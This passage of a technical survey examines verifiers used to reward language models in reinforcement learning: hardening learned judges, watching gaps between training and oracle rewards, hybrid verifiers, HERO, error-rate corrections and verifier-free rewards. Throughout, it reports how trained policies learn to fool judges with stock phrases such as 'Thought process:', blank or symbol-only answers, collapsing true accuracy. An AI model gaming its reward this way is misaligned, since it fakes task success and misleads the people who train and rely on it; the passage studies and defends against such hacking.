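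The collapse with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge showed that high accuracy doesn't prevent hacking. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, general-verifier scored only 67.7% on Yan and colleagues' standard set, far below Qwen2.5-72B, yet Huang and colleagues saw no hacking in their runs with it. A ranking by accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to what happens in training. These results don't show that general-verifier is the better verifier, because the setups differed and it judged only answers that Math-Verify had rejected.

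The probes also don't reliably predict hacking. General-verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of competition problems, but the policies trained with it never exploited this weakness. A bad probe result means an exploit exists, but whether a particular policy finds it is partly luck.

#### The training run with xVerify-3B

The best evidence for xVerify as a reward comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepscaleR with xVerify-3B placed after Math-Verify. The table shows four of the seven checkpoints they report, and its last column gives the score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

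| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4326 | 0.4315 | 6.9% |
| 250 | 0.5083 | 0.5047 | 15.2% |
| 400 | 0.5551 | 0.5516 | 16.2% |
| 550 | 0.5555 | 0.5527 | 21.7% |

The gap between the two rewards never exceeded 0.004 and didn't grow. The run continued for 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned generative verifier had failed.

A clean training run is still only one run, and the same arithmetic applies to runs as to probes. If a verifier causes a collapse in a share $c$ of runs, the chance of $k$ clean runs in a row is $(1-c)^k$. One clean run is compatible with any $c$ up to 95%, and even ten clean runs only lower the limit to 26%. Few developers can afford ten runs, so the probe results and the clean run are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

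### Hardening

If the probes reveal a weakness, the developer can retrain the verifier on examples of it. Zhao and colleagues randomly chose 20,000 questions from the 160,000 examples used to train Multi-sub RM. They had GPT-4o-mini solve each question step by step, kept only the first sentence of the solution, and labelled it NO. A typical first sentence only restates what the question asks for, such as the average donation. After checking that none of the added sentences matched the ten test responses, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined 180,000 examples.

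The hardened 7B verifier accepted 0.1% of the short worthless responses on average and 2.9% in the worst case. The 32B version accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case. Learning to reject opening sentences also made the models reject blanks and punctuation marks, which were not in the added examples.

Multi-sub RM is the right comparison for the 7B model because it has the same base model, and it already accepted only 1.1%. Most of the robustness therefore came from the original fine-tuning, and the added sentences removed most of the remaining false acceptances. The largest gain was on open-ended general questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%.

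Ordinary accuracy hardly changed. The hardened 7B model scored 94.5% on Yan and colleagues' standard set, against 95.0% for Multi-sub RM, and 84.4% on the hard set, against 82.5%. With easy questions, the opening sentence can already give the answer. Anyone who copies the method should first remove such sentences, because labelling them NO would teach the verifier to reject correct responses.

Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy with either hardened verifier or test either one on long random text or fake verdicts. They suggest that phrases at the end of a response, such as a claim to have checked the result, might also work as triggers, but they leave that to later research.

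Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu tested hardening in training by fine-tuning a judge on the triggers their search had found. Over ten random seeds, the average number of false acceptances in a GRPO run fell from 655 to 42, and the hardened judge prevented all eight collapses that false acceptances had caused on two datasets. But a new search still found triggers that worked on the hardened judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The experiment used a single pairing of policy and judge, and another policy might find triggers that this one missed. Developers should therefore search for new triggers after each round of hardening instead of only repeating the old probes.

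### Watching the run

During training, the developer should plot the oracle reward next to the training reward, as Huang and colleagues did, because a growing gap between the two is the clearest sign of reward hacking.

The gap between the verifier's reward and the oracle's can also be small when the verifier makes many errors, because it equals the false acceptances minus the false rejections. If the verifier accepts 30 responses that the oracle rejects, and rejects 30 that the oracle accepts, the two rewards are identical. It is safer to log false acceptances and false rejections separately and read some of the responses that only the verifier accepted.

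The developer can check for some warning signs without a second judge. Besides response length and KL divergence, they can log the share of rollouts with identical text and the length of the extracted answer. A final answer several times longer than any reference answer in the training set is suspicious.

A stopping rule should be set before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue. One possible rule is to stop if the gap exceeds its early level by more than 0.02 at two checkpoints in a row. The gap stayed below 0.004 in the xVerify run and reached about 0.2 in Huang and colleagues' hacked run on general science, so 0.02 is well between them. It is also larger than chance would normally produce, since the gap has a standard error of about 0.0045 if the verifier and the oracle disagree on 2% of 1,000 responses.

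Checkpoints have to be frequent enough for the rule to work. The runs that collapsed onto empty outputs did so within about 170 steps, so checking every 50 steps would allow about three checks in that time. After stopping, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the gap opened, add the responses that exploited the verifier to its training data as wrong answers, and probe the retrained verifier before resuming.

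Letting a perfect verifier judge some of the training steps is less effective. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, runs that had plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

### When the oracle is fooled too

The oracle is usually another language model, so it needs the same probes as the verifier. Suppose a policy has collapsed and answers every question with "Thought process:". In Zhao and colleagues' results on MATH, Qwen2.5-72B accepts this response 87.8% of the time, GPT-4o 22.3% and Llama-3-70B 88.7%. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier and GPT-4o as the oracle, the gap between their rewards would be about 0.66, which would trigger the alarm, although the oracle's reward of 0.22 would still overstate a true accuracy of zero. With Llama-3-70B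 as the oracle, the gap would be close to zero and would not trigger the alarm.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent ones would. They also describe a case in which policies trained against reasoning judges, on tasks without reference answers, learned to write responses that fooled both those judges and a more trusted one.

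A different kind of check is more useful, such as a held-out benchmark with whole-number answers scored by a rule-based verifier. A policy that has switched to symbols or stock phrases will fail it. Such a benchmark won't reveal hacking confined to other kinds of answer, such as long formulas. For those, a person can read 50 accepted responses from each checkpoint. If 10% of the accepted responses are hacks, the sample will almost certainly contain at least one, but if only 1% are, the chance is about 39%.

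## Combining rules with a learned verifier

The usual way to combine rules with a learned verifier is a hybrid verifier, which checks every response with the rules and then uses a language model to check only those the rules rejected. A response earns the reward if it passes either check. Rechecking the responses that the rules accepted would gain little, because those acceptances are nearly always right.

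### What the second verdict adds

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 responses, half of them correct. The rules accept 86% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones. Of the responses the rules reject, the learned verifier accepts 60% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct responses | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules accept | 430 | 0 |
| Model accepts after the rules reject | 42 | 10 |
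| Both reject | 28 | 490 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

Recall rises from 86% to 94%, and precision falls from 100% to about 98%. The model judges 570 responses instead of 1,000, which saves time.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends mostly on the rules. Let $R$ be their recall, $m$ the model's recall on the answers they reject, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that the model accepts. The hybrid's recall is $R+(1-R)m$ and its false-positive rate is $f$. Adding the model therefore changes $J$, the quantity that sets the speed of learning in Rad and colleagues' analysis of random errors, by

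$$(1-R)\,m-f.$$

In the example, the change is $0.084-0.02$, so the model helps as long as it accepts fewer than 8.4% of wrong answers. This limit drops to 4.2% when the rules have a recall of 93%, as Math-Verify does on mathematics, and rises to about 32% when recall is 47%, as Math-Verify's is on general science. In one of the tests described earlier, General-verifier accepted about a third of the wrong answers, which would make a mathematics verifier worse.

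The combination works less well on hard questions. If only 100 of the 1,000 responses are correct, the learned verifier recovers 8 correct answers but admits 18 wrong ones, and precision falls to 84%. In training, the rules give no signal on a question when all eight rollouts are wrong. If the learned verifier accepts 2% of wrong answers at random, it will accept at least one wrong answer in about 15% of such groups, and the update will reward that answer.

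Huang and colleagues measured several hybrids on responses from their larger long-reasoning model. The table shows their results averaged over the four mathematics datasets. Math-Verify alone had a recall of 92.9% and a precision of 99.5%.

| Learned verifier | Recall, alone | Recall, after Math-Verify | Precision, after Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 1.5B reasoning model | 76.1% | 95.7% | 98.0% |
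| The same model, fine-tuned | 90.6% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 95.2% | 98.1% | 99.4% |
| general-verifier | 97.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |

The untuned model rejects nearly a quarter of correct answers when used alone, which Huang and colleagues attribute to small models overthinking easy cases. These errors hardly matter in the hybrid, because the rules have already accepted most of those answers. A weak model can therefore be useful for checking the answers that the rules reject, even if it would be a poor replacement for the rules.

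### Every wrong answer still reaches the model

The hybrid verifier passes answers that the rules reject to the model. It therefore rejects a correct answer only if both the rules and the model reject it, but it rewards a wrong answer if either accepts it. This means the rules can't block an answer that exploits the model. For example, they reject a lone bracket or a page of random text, but the model may then accept it.

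Suppose half of the 500 wrong responses in the example now contain a trigger that the model accepts 80% of the time. The hybrid then accepts 205 wrong answers instead of 10, and its precision falls to 70%. If the policy then writes only the trigger, the rules accept nothing and the hybrid's verdicts are the same as the model's. Huang and colleagues' policy hacked a hybrid that used the fine-tuned 1.5B model as its learned part, even though that model's figures in the table are slightly better than the untuned model's.

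A developer can put a simple filter between the rules and the learned verifier. It might drop any extracted answer that contains no letter or digit, or that is several times longer than the longest reference answer. This would stop a lone bracket and most long random text, but not a stock phrase such as "Thought process:". The choice of model matters more. Huang and colleagues recommend a discriminative model because those resisted their probes best.

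### Hybrids in training

Huang and colleagues' hybrid with the untuned 1.5B model averaged 57.3 on the six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for Math-Verify alone. Scores rose from 15.3% to 20.4% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and from 37.5% to 41.2% on Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science problems, but changed by less than two points on three of the other four benchmarks.

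A run took about three days on 32 GPUs, so the 25.7% of extra training time is roughly 18 hours. Huang and colleagues report that giving the rules-only run more computation did not close the gap, so using those hours for more rules-only training would not have achieved the same result. To save memory, they kept the verifier on the same GPUs as the policy and moved it off whenever it was idle.

On Skywork-OR1 and in general science, the hybrid that beat the rules alone used general-verifier rather than the untuned model. The science gain was 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, or seven of 198 questions, which is within the range of chance for a single run. A large gain would be expected in science, because Math-Verify rejects more than half of the correct answers there.

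#### TinyV

Xu and colleagues built a small model, TinyV, to be the second judge. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to read the question, the reference answer and the boxed answer and to return only "True" or "False". TinyV runs only when the PRIME verifier has rejected a response.

Some of the verifier's training data came from Xu and colleagues' dataset study, specifically the rejected answers that two larger models had re-examined. Xu and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write variants of the reference answers, with different LaTeX, rounded numbers or equivalent expressions, and language models checked the results. This produced 638,000 labelled examples, from which they drew 159,000, half of them correct.

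Some of these choices may make TinyV lenient. On hard questions, far fewer than half of the rejected answers will be correct, so a model trained on an even split of correct and incorrect answers may accept too often. The prompt also describes the task as finding correct answers that another verifier has wrongly rejected. The wrong answers in the real data came from a reasoning model's attempts to solve the problems, so they provide little training in rejecting empty or meaningless answers.

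Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 questions because the PRIME verifier had rejected correct answers to them, then trained two policies on those questions. The table compares training with the PRIME verifier alone to training with TinyV added.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.64% | 68.68% | 62.65% | 69.08% |
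| MATH | 72.40% | 73.40% | 79.80% | 80.80% |
| AMC | 44.58% | 43.37% | 48.19% | 53.01% |
| Olympiad | 31.65% | 32.40% | 38.04% | 37.00% |
| Average | 51.82% | 54.46% | 57.17% | 59.97% |

Most of the improvement is on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 questions that Xu and colleagues made from cases where the PRIME verifier had rejected a correct answer. Excluding that benchmark, the average gain is 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The largest gain on any other benchmark is 4.8 points on AMC, or four questions, since the AMC percentages appear to come from a set of 83.

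How the benchmarks were scored could bias the comparison in either direction. Xu and colleagues scored MATH, AMC and Olympiad with the PRIME verifier, which would reject correct answers written in forms that TinyV had rewarded during training. They scored HardVerify-Math with a language model, which may accept rounded or incomplete answers as TinyV does. The results show that TinyV helps on questions whose answers are hard to check, but they are weak evidence that it improves mathematical reasoning in general.

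TinyV added about 6% to the time per training step, far less than the reasoning model in Huang and colleagues' hybrid. Xu and colleagues also trained a version that writes an analysis before its verdict. It produced policies of about the same quality, but the run took 53.73 hours instead of 18.71.

Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate. Neither policy's accuracy collapsed, so neither seems to have found a serious exploit. Still, anyone who wants to use TinyV should first measure how often it accepts wrong answers and test it on empty responses.

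### HERO: the rules set the band

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use the opposite arrangement, in which the learned part can't overrule the rules. Their method, HERO, adds a reward model that scores each response without seeing the reference answer. The rules' verdict decides which of two narrow bands the reward falls in, and the reward model's score $s$ decides where in that band:

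$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha u & \text{if the rules reject}\\[2pt] 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if the rules accept}\end{cases}\qquad u=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}+\epsilon}$$

The minimum and maximum are taken over the rollouts for the same question that received the same verdict, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a rejected response always gets a lower reward than an accepted one, whatever the reward model's scores.

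This also applies to correct answers that the rules reject. The table uses the earlier group of eight rollouts, two of them correct, and compares the advantages when the rules reject one or both of the correct ones. It assumes that the hybrid's model accepts the correct answers that the rules reject, and that HERO's reward model gives both correct rollouts the same score and all the wrong ones the same lower score.

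| Reward | One rejected: accepted correct rollout | One rejected: rejected correct rollout | One rejected: wrong rollouts | Both rejected: correct rollouts | Both rejected: wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| HERO | +2.63 | −0.11 | −0.42 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

If the rules accept one of the correct rollouts, HERO still pushes the policy away from the other, though less strongly. If they reject both, HERO can restore the full training signal, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns a reward difference of 0.1 into a full-sized advantage.

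The same division removes the protection of the narrow band. When the rules reject every rollout, the advantages come entirely from the reward model and are nearly the same whether $\alpha$ is 0.05 or 0.5. If all eight rollouts are wrong, the update still favours the ones that the reward model scores highest. Training on such groups could spread a trigger that the reward model scores highly. When the rules accept all eight, HERO pushes the policy away from the correct responses that the reward model scores lowest.

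HERO also gives more weight to questions on which the reward model's scores vary widely. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of those scores for one question and $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, every reward for that question is multiplied by

$$w=w_{\min}+\frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}.$$

The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for $w$, and the appendix gives 0.4 to 3. As written, though, the weight would have no effect in standard GRPO, because multiplying all the rewards in a group by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. Tao and colleagues nevertheless report that it raised the score on HardVerify-Math from 69.4% to 73.2%. Either they applied the weight to the advantages, as their name for the step suggests, or they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, or the difference is due to chance.

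#### Results

Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base a short round of supervised training, then trained it on three sets of 2,000 questions. The rule-based verifier was Math-Verify, as packaged in verl, and the reward model was AceMath-7B-RM. The columns give average scores on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on two benchmarks, including HardVerify-Math, for which GPT-4o judged the answers.

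| Training questions | Reward | Easy-to-check benchmarks | Hard-to-check benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Easy to check | Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% |
| Easy to check | Rules alone | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Easy to check | HERO | 62.0% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Reward model alone | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Hard to check | Rules alone | 47.4% | 54.2% |
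| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Reward model alone | 55.1% | 54.0% |
| Mixed | Rules alone | 56.1% | 58.9% |
| Mixed | HERO | 58.8% | 64.1% |

HERO scored highest in every comparison. It also beat the rules by two to seven points with a weaker starting model, OctoThinker-8B. On easy-to-check benchmarks, its lead over the rules was largest after training on hard-to-check questions, where training with the rules left the policy slightly worse than before. This fits the table of advantages, because the rules reject every answer in many of the groups those questions produce.

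However, Tao and colleagues classed a question as hard to check if a generated solution to it failed the rule-based check. Some of those solutions were probably wrong, so the set mixes answers that are hard to check with problems that are hard to solve. HERO's gain on this set may come partly from ranking failed attempts rather than from recovering correct answers.

A simple weighted sum of the rules' verdict and the reward model's score worked much less well than HERO, reaching at best 61.4% on HardVerify-Math, compared with HERO's 73.2%. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

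The reward model on its own was easy to exploit. When it was the only reward on hard-to-check questions, its average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH fell from about 75% to almost zero. HERO's scores did not collapse this way, although the reward model is also its only signal when the rules reject every answer in a group. It would help to log how often that happens and track an oracle reward on those groups.

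Tao and colleagues also trained with language models as verifiers. On the mixed questions, using a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier came within a point of HERO on both averages. They seem to have used these verifiers without applying rules first, so the comparison doesn't show whether HERO would beat an ordinary hybrid.

### Correcting the update for known error rates

A developer can also leave the verdicts alone and adjust the training update for the errors they are known to contain. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two such corrections, backward and forward. El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward one, which replaces the verdict $\tilde r$ with

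$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J},\qquad J=1-\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}.$$

El Mansouri and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 2.0% and a false rejection rate of 39.2% for AceMath-7B-RM. At these rates, the corrected reward is 1.67 for an accepted response and −0.03 for a rejected one. A correct response is accepted 60.8% of the time, so its reward averages exactly 1, while the reward for a wrong response averages exactly 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, though it can still be badly wrong for any single response.

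The forward correction instead weights the terms of the update. It needs only the false-negative rate, which suits rule-based verifiers because their false acceptances are too rare to measure well. It can weight an accepted response by $\mathrm{FNR}$ and a rejected one by $\mathrm{FNR}-1$. The weight then averages 0 for correct responses and $-J$ for wrong ones, so the expected update points in the same direction as with perfect verdicts but is smaller. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training, and that the forward one converged faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

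#### Why GRPO cancels the backward correction

The backward correction subtracts one constant and divides by another. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which undoes both steps. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without errors. They take the variance of the corrected rewards and remove the part that the errors added:

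$$Z=\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\mathrm{FNR}(1-\mathrm{FNR})+(1-\bar r)\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{J^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean corrected reward. The update divides by $\sqrt{Z}$. In a small group, $Z$ can come out negative, so the algorithm sets a small positive minimum.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so it doesn't cancel the correction. But with one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, the correction just multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Apart from the overall step size, this is the same as multiplying the KL penalty's weight by $J$. A developer who already tunes that weight may gain little from the correction.

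#### The gains

The table shows accuracy on grade-school arithmetic problems when El Mansouri and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO and two off-the-shelf reward models, whose scores they converted to accept-or-reject verdicts.

| Reward model | Policy | Uncorrected | Corrected | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% | 6.7 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% | 2.3 |
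| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% | 4.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% | 2.3 |

The correction helped in all four cases, but another experiment by El Mansouri and colleagues suggests that chance differences between runs can be large. They trained with standard GRPO and the backward correction alone, without the adjusted standard deviation. By their argument, this should be equivalent to using no correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82% with one reward model and rose from 72.37% to 73.13% with the other. They take the fall as evidence that the adjustment is necessary, but a gap of 3.65 points between equivalent methods is more likely to be chance. Three of the four gains in the table are smaller than five points.

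In their tests with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% when trained with the correction, compared with 65.7% when trained with perfect verdicts. They suggest that the correction acts as regularization. But the correction can at best restore the clean signal on average, so this gain too may be mostly chance.

#### Estimating the false-negative rate

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of their data to estimate the error rates. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the false-negative rate during training, by having a small language model re-check answers that the rules rejected, though it doesn't need to check all of them.

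In the opening example, the rules reject 570 responses, of which 70 are correct. Suppose the model checks a random 10% of these, or 57 responses, about 7 of them correct. A perfect judge would accept only those 7, which scales up to 70 and gives the true rate of $70/500$, or 14%. The model in the example accepts about four of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones, so the estimate is about 11%. Pooling a few hundred checks over several batches would reduce the sampling error but not this bias.

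If the developer uses the model only for this estimate, a policy can't earn a reward by fooling the model. Accepting a nonsense answer would inflate the estimated error rate, but the rules would still give that answer a 0. This is an advantage over the hybrid, which also needs ten times as many verdicts.

However, the correction doesn't identify which rejected answers were correct. If the rules reject all eight rollouts for a question, their corrected rewards are all equal, so subtracting the group's mean still leaves no training signal. A single average error rate also fits individual questions badly, because rules that reject 14% of correct answers overall may reject hardly any correct whole numbers but nearly all correct answers written in words.

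#### Exploitable errors remain

Both corrections assume that the verifier's errors are random once the correctness of the response is known, and a trigger breaks this assumption. As long as $J$ is positive, the backward correction gives every accepted response a higher reward than every rejected one, so an empty response that the verifier accepts earns the same 1.67 as a correct solution. The forward correction also favours accepted responses, whatever they contain, so both corrections still reward the policy for producing the trigger.

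Updating the error rates during the run wouldn't solve this. As the trigger spreads, the verifier accepts more wrong answers, and $J$ shrinks towards zero. Dividing by a smaller $J$ increases the reward for each accepted response, including those with the trigger. If $J$ falls below zero, the reward changes sign, and the formula penalises correct answers that the verifier accepts.

Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested most remedies for verifier errors against only one kind of error. El Mansouri and colleagues tested their correction with randomly flipped rewards and with reward models that their policies did not visibly exploit. These tests don't show how the correction would work in a run like the one where the policy ended up outputting single symbols.

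## Restricting the questions, or rewarding without a verifier

A developer can avoid choosing between rules and a judge by using only questions whose answers rules can check. Alternatively, the developer can drop the verifier and reward the policy for reasoning that makes the reference answer likely.

### Keeping questions that rules can check

*DAPO* used only whole-number answers in its training set. If an answer had another form, a language model rewrote the question so that its answer was a whole number. For example, if the original answer was $(a+\sqrt b)/c$, the new question asked for $a+b+c$.

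The larger root of $2x^2-6x+1=0$ is $(3+\sqrt7)/2$. If the question asks for $a+b+c$, with the root written as $(a+\sqrt b)/c$ for integers $a$, $b$ and $c$, the converted reference would be 12. String matching can check that, but the question must also specify the smallest possible positive $c$, because the same root equals $(6+\sqrt{28})/4$, which gives 38. The new wording reveals the form of the answer, and a wrong answer can now pass, since $(7+\sqrt3)/2$ also gives 12.

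Big-Math, the collection behind the 250,000 problems in *TinyV*, relies more on filters. It excludes proofs, yes-or-no questions and questions with several parts, and it turns multiple-choice questions into open ones. Deleting the options can leave a question with several correct answers. "Which of these divides 91: 3, 7, 11 or 17?" has one right option, but 1, 7, 13 and 91 are all correct once the options are gone. Asking for the smallest prime factor of 91 restores a single answer. The PRIME verifier still rejects many correct answers on this collection, which shows that filters like these guarantee much less than whole-number answers do.

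FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, accepts as answers only numbers and objects that SymPy can represent. Instead of requesting a proof that an equation has finitely many solutions, a problem writer could ask how many there are. If the writer wants the solutions themselves, the reference answer can be a SymPy set, so their order doesn't matter. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, object that restricting answers this way excludes many problems and leaves scores sensitive to small formatting or syntax errors.

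Their own benchmark has 400 olympiad problems, some of which they reworded so that every problem has a short answer. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still checks the answers, but short answers are easier for a model to judge too. On 800 responses that people had also graded, it accepted 1 of 275 wrong answers and rejected 8 of 525 correct ones.

### What the restriction costs

A policy trained only on questions with simple answers may not learn to produce complicated ones. Xu and colleagues used a rule-based verifier to train Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 DeepscaleR questions, whose answers are mostly numbers or simple expressions, and the model scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. Their runs on harder-to-check Big-Math questions, described earlier, reached 58.6% with the rule-based verifier alone and 68.7% with TinyV.

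The gap between 53.0% and 58.6% is about 14 questions and could be chance, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed a similar gap (55.8% against 62.7%). The question sets also differ in other ways. Xu and colleagues selected the Big-Math questions for difficulty but drew the DeepscaleR ones at random. Half of HardVerify-Math comes from Big-Math, so the Big-Math policies were trained on questions from the same source. On AMC, a set of competition problems, DeepscaleR training gave the lowest score of the three with one model and the highest with the other.

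Aggarwal and colleagues separated the effect of the questions from that of the verifier. They built a training set of about 249,000 questions whose answers, like those in their benchmark, are full expressions such as matrices and piecewise functions. gpt-oss-120b wrote the questions from lists of mathematics and physics topics, then answered each question eight times. If the model judged at least five of the eight answers equivalent, that answer became the reference.

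They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on these questions or on DeepscaleR, with three verifiers. The last column averages eight scores, four from the full-expression benchmark and four from numerical and multiple-choice tests.

| Training questions | Verifier | Full-expression benchmark | All eight scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11.3% | 13.3% |
| DeepscaleR | Math-Verify | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| DeepscaleR | general-verifier | 25.8% | 29.9% |
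| DeepscaleR | gpt-oss-120b | 26.4% | 30.5% |
| Full expressions | Math-Verify | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Full expressions | general-verifier | 8.3% | 9.5% |
| Full expressions | gpt-oss-120b | 29.7% | 31.8% |

(The paper prints 27.42% for DeepscaleR with gpt-oss-120b, but the four scores behind that figure average 26.42%.)

Restricting the questions was clearly better for a developer with only a rule-based verifier. With Math-Verify, the policy trained on DeepscaleR scored nine points higher than the one trained on full expressions, even on full-expression answers. With the strongest verifier, the policy trained on full expressions scored higher, but only by about three points on those answers and just over one point overall.

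In this experiment, training with general-verifier left the policy worse than before, although Huang and colleagues saw no hacking with that verifier on competition mathematics. The policy's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues blame the verifier's errors. Without an oracle reward for that run, it is hard to tell whether the policy exploited the verifier or simply learned from bad verdicts.

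In another experiment, they isolated the effect of answer format by having gpt-oss-120b write new questions on the same topics, with either numerical or multiple-choice answers. Training on the numerical questions gave 27.3% on full expressions and 31.2% overall. The restriction therefore lowered the score by about two points on full expressions, where it should hurt most, and by almost nothing elsewhere. It raised the score on the 2024 examination from 22.7% to 27.0%.

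Multiple-choice questions are the easiest of all to check, but they were much worse for training. The policy scored 25.2% overall, and only 29.3% on GPQA-Diamond, which is itself multiple-choice, compared with 43.5% after training on numerical answers. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that the policy learns to work backwards from the options. Stronger models seem to rely on options as well. OpenAI's o3 scored 69.1% on one set of questions with options and 57.2% without them. (The paper's text gives 62.9% for the second figure, but that is the average for the whole full-expression benchmark.)

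A developer can use both answer formats. Averaging the weights of two policies, one trained on numerical answers and the other on full expressions, gave the best overall score, 33.2%, but required two training runs. A single run on the mixed questions gave 29.9%.

Restricting training questions to one subject can also hurt performance. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B using rule-based rewards on either DAPO's mathematics questions or non-mathematical questions from many fields. The non-mathematical questions gave better results on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems (52.2% against 50.3%), and on Minerva Math (54.9% against 50.6%), even though their answers are harder to check with rules.

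### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate how likely the policy was to give the reference answer after its own reasoning. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this probability as the reward in a method called VeriFree.

The policy reads a question $x$, writes reasoning $z$ and stops where its answer would begin. The program appends the reference answer $y^*$ and runs the policy once over the whole text to read off the probability of each reference token. The reward is the product of these probabilities, $\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$, and training maximises its average over the reasoning that the policy writes:

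$$J_{\text{VeriFree}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big].$$

If the reference is the only correct string, this is the same objective as exact matching. A verifier that matches strings gives 1 to $y^*$ and 0 to everything else, so the expected reward after reasoning $z$ is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]=\pi(y^*\mid x,z),$$

because every term except the one for $y^*$ is zero.

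The two rewards have the same average, but exact matching is noisier. If the policy writes the reference answer 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning, exact matching gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that VeriFree's updates never vary more than those from exact matching. The difference matters most on hard questions. If each of eight rollouts has a 1% chance of ending in the right answer, a verifier rejects all eight 92% of the time, and the policy then learns nothing from them. VeriFree can still favour reasoning that gives the reference a 2% chance over reasoning that gives it 0.5%.

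The update also makes the reference answer more likely after the reasoning, weighted by the same probability. Zhou and colleagues describe reasoning that arrives at 7 apples when the answer is 6. Two earlier methods would train the policy at full weight to write 6 after that reasoning, which teaches it to ignore its own working. VeriFree gives the example very little weight because the policy was unlikely to write 6 after that reasoning.

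VeriFree needs no second model in memory, but in practice it also restricts the questions. A product of many token probabilities can be tiny, so Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with reference answers shorter than seven tokens.

#### Averaging the tokens instead

Yu and colleagues' method, RLPR, removes this limit by taking the mean of the token probabilities:

$$r=\frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t}\pi(y^*_t\mid x,z,y^*_{<t}).$$

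In an example from Yu and colleagues, one piece of reasoning gives three reference tokens probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and another gives 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The products differ by a factor of five, but the means are 0.54 and 0.55. When they used the product on their own questions, which include longer answers, the score on TheoremQA fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the model's 41.4% before training.

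RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and replaces negative results with zero. This baseline is the same for every rollout of a question, so GRPO would cancel it by subtracting the group's mean, and only the cut-off at zero would have an effect. Yu and colleagues report that leaving out the whole step lowered scores by 2.7 points on TheoremQA and 2.4 on Minerva Math. The drop could come from the missing cut-off or from chance.

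### A correct answer in another form

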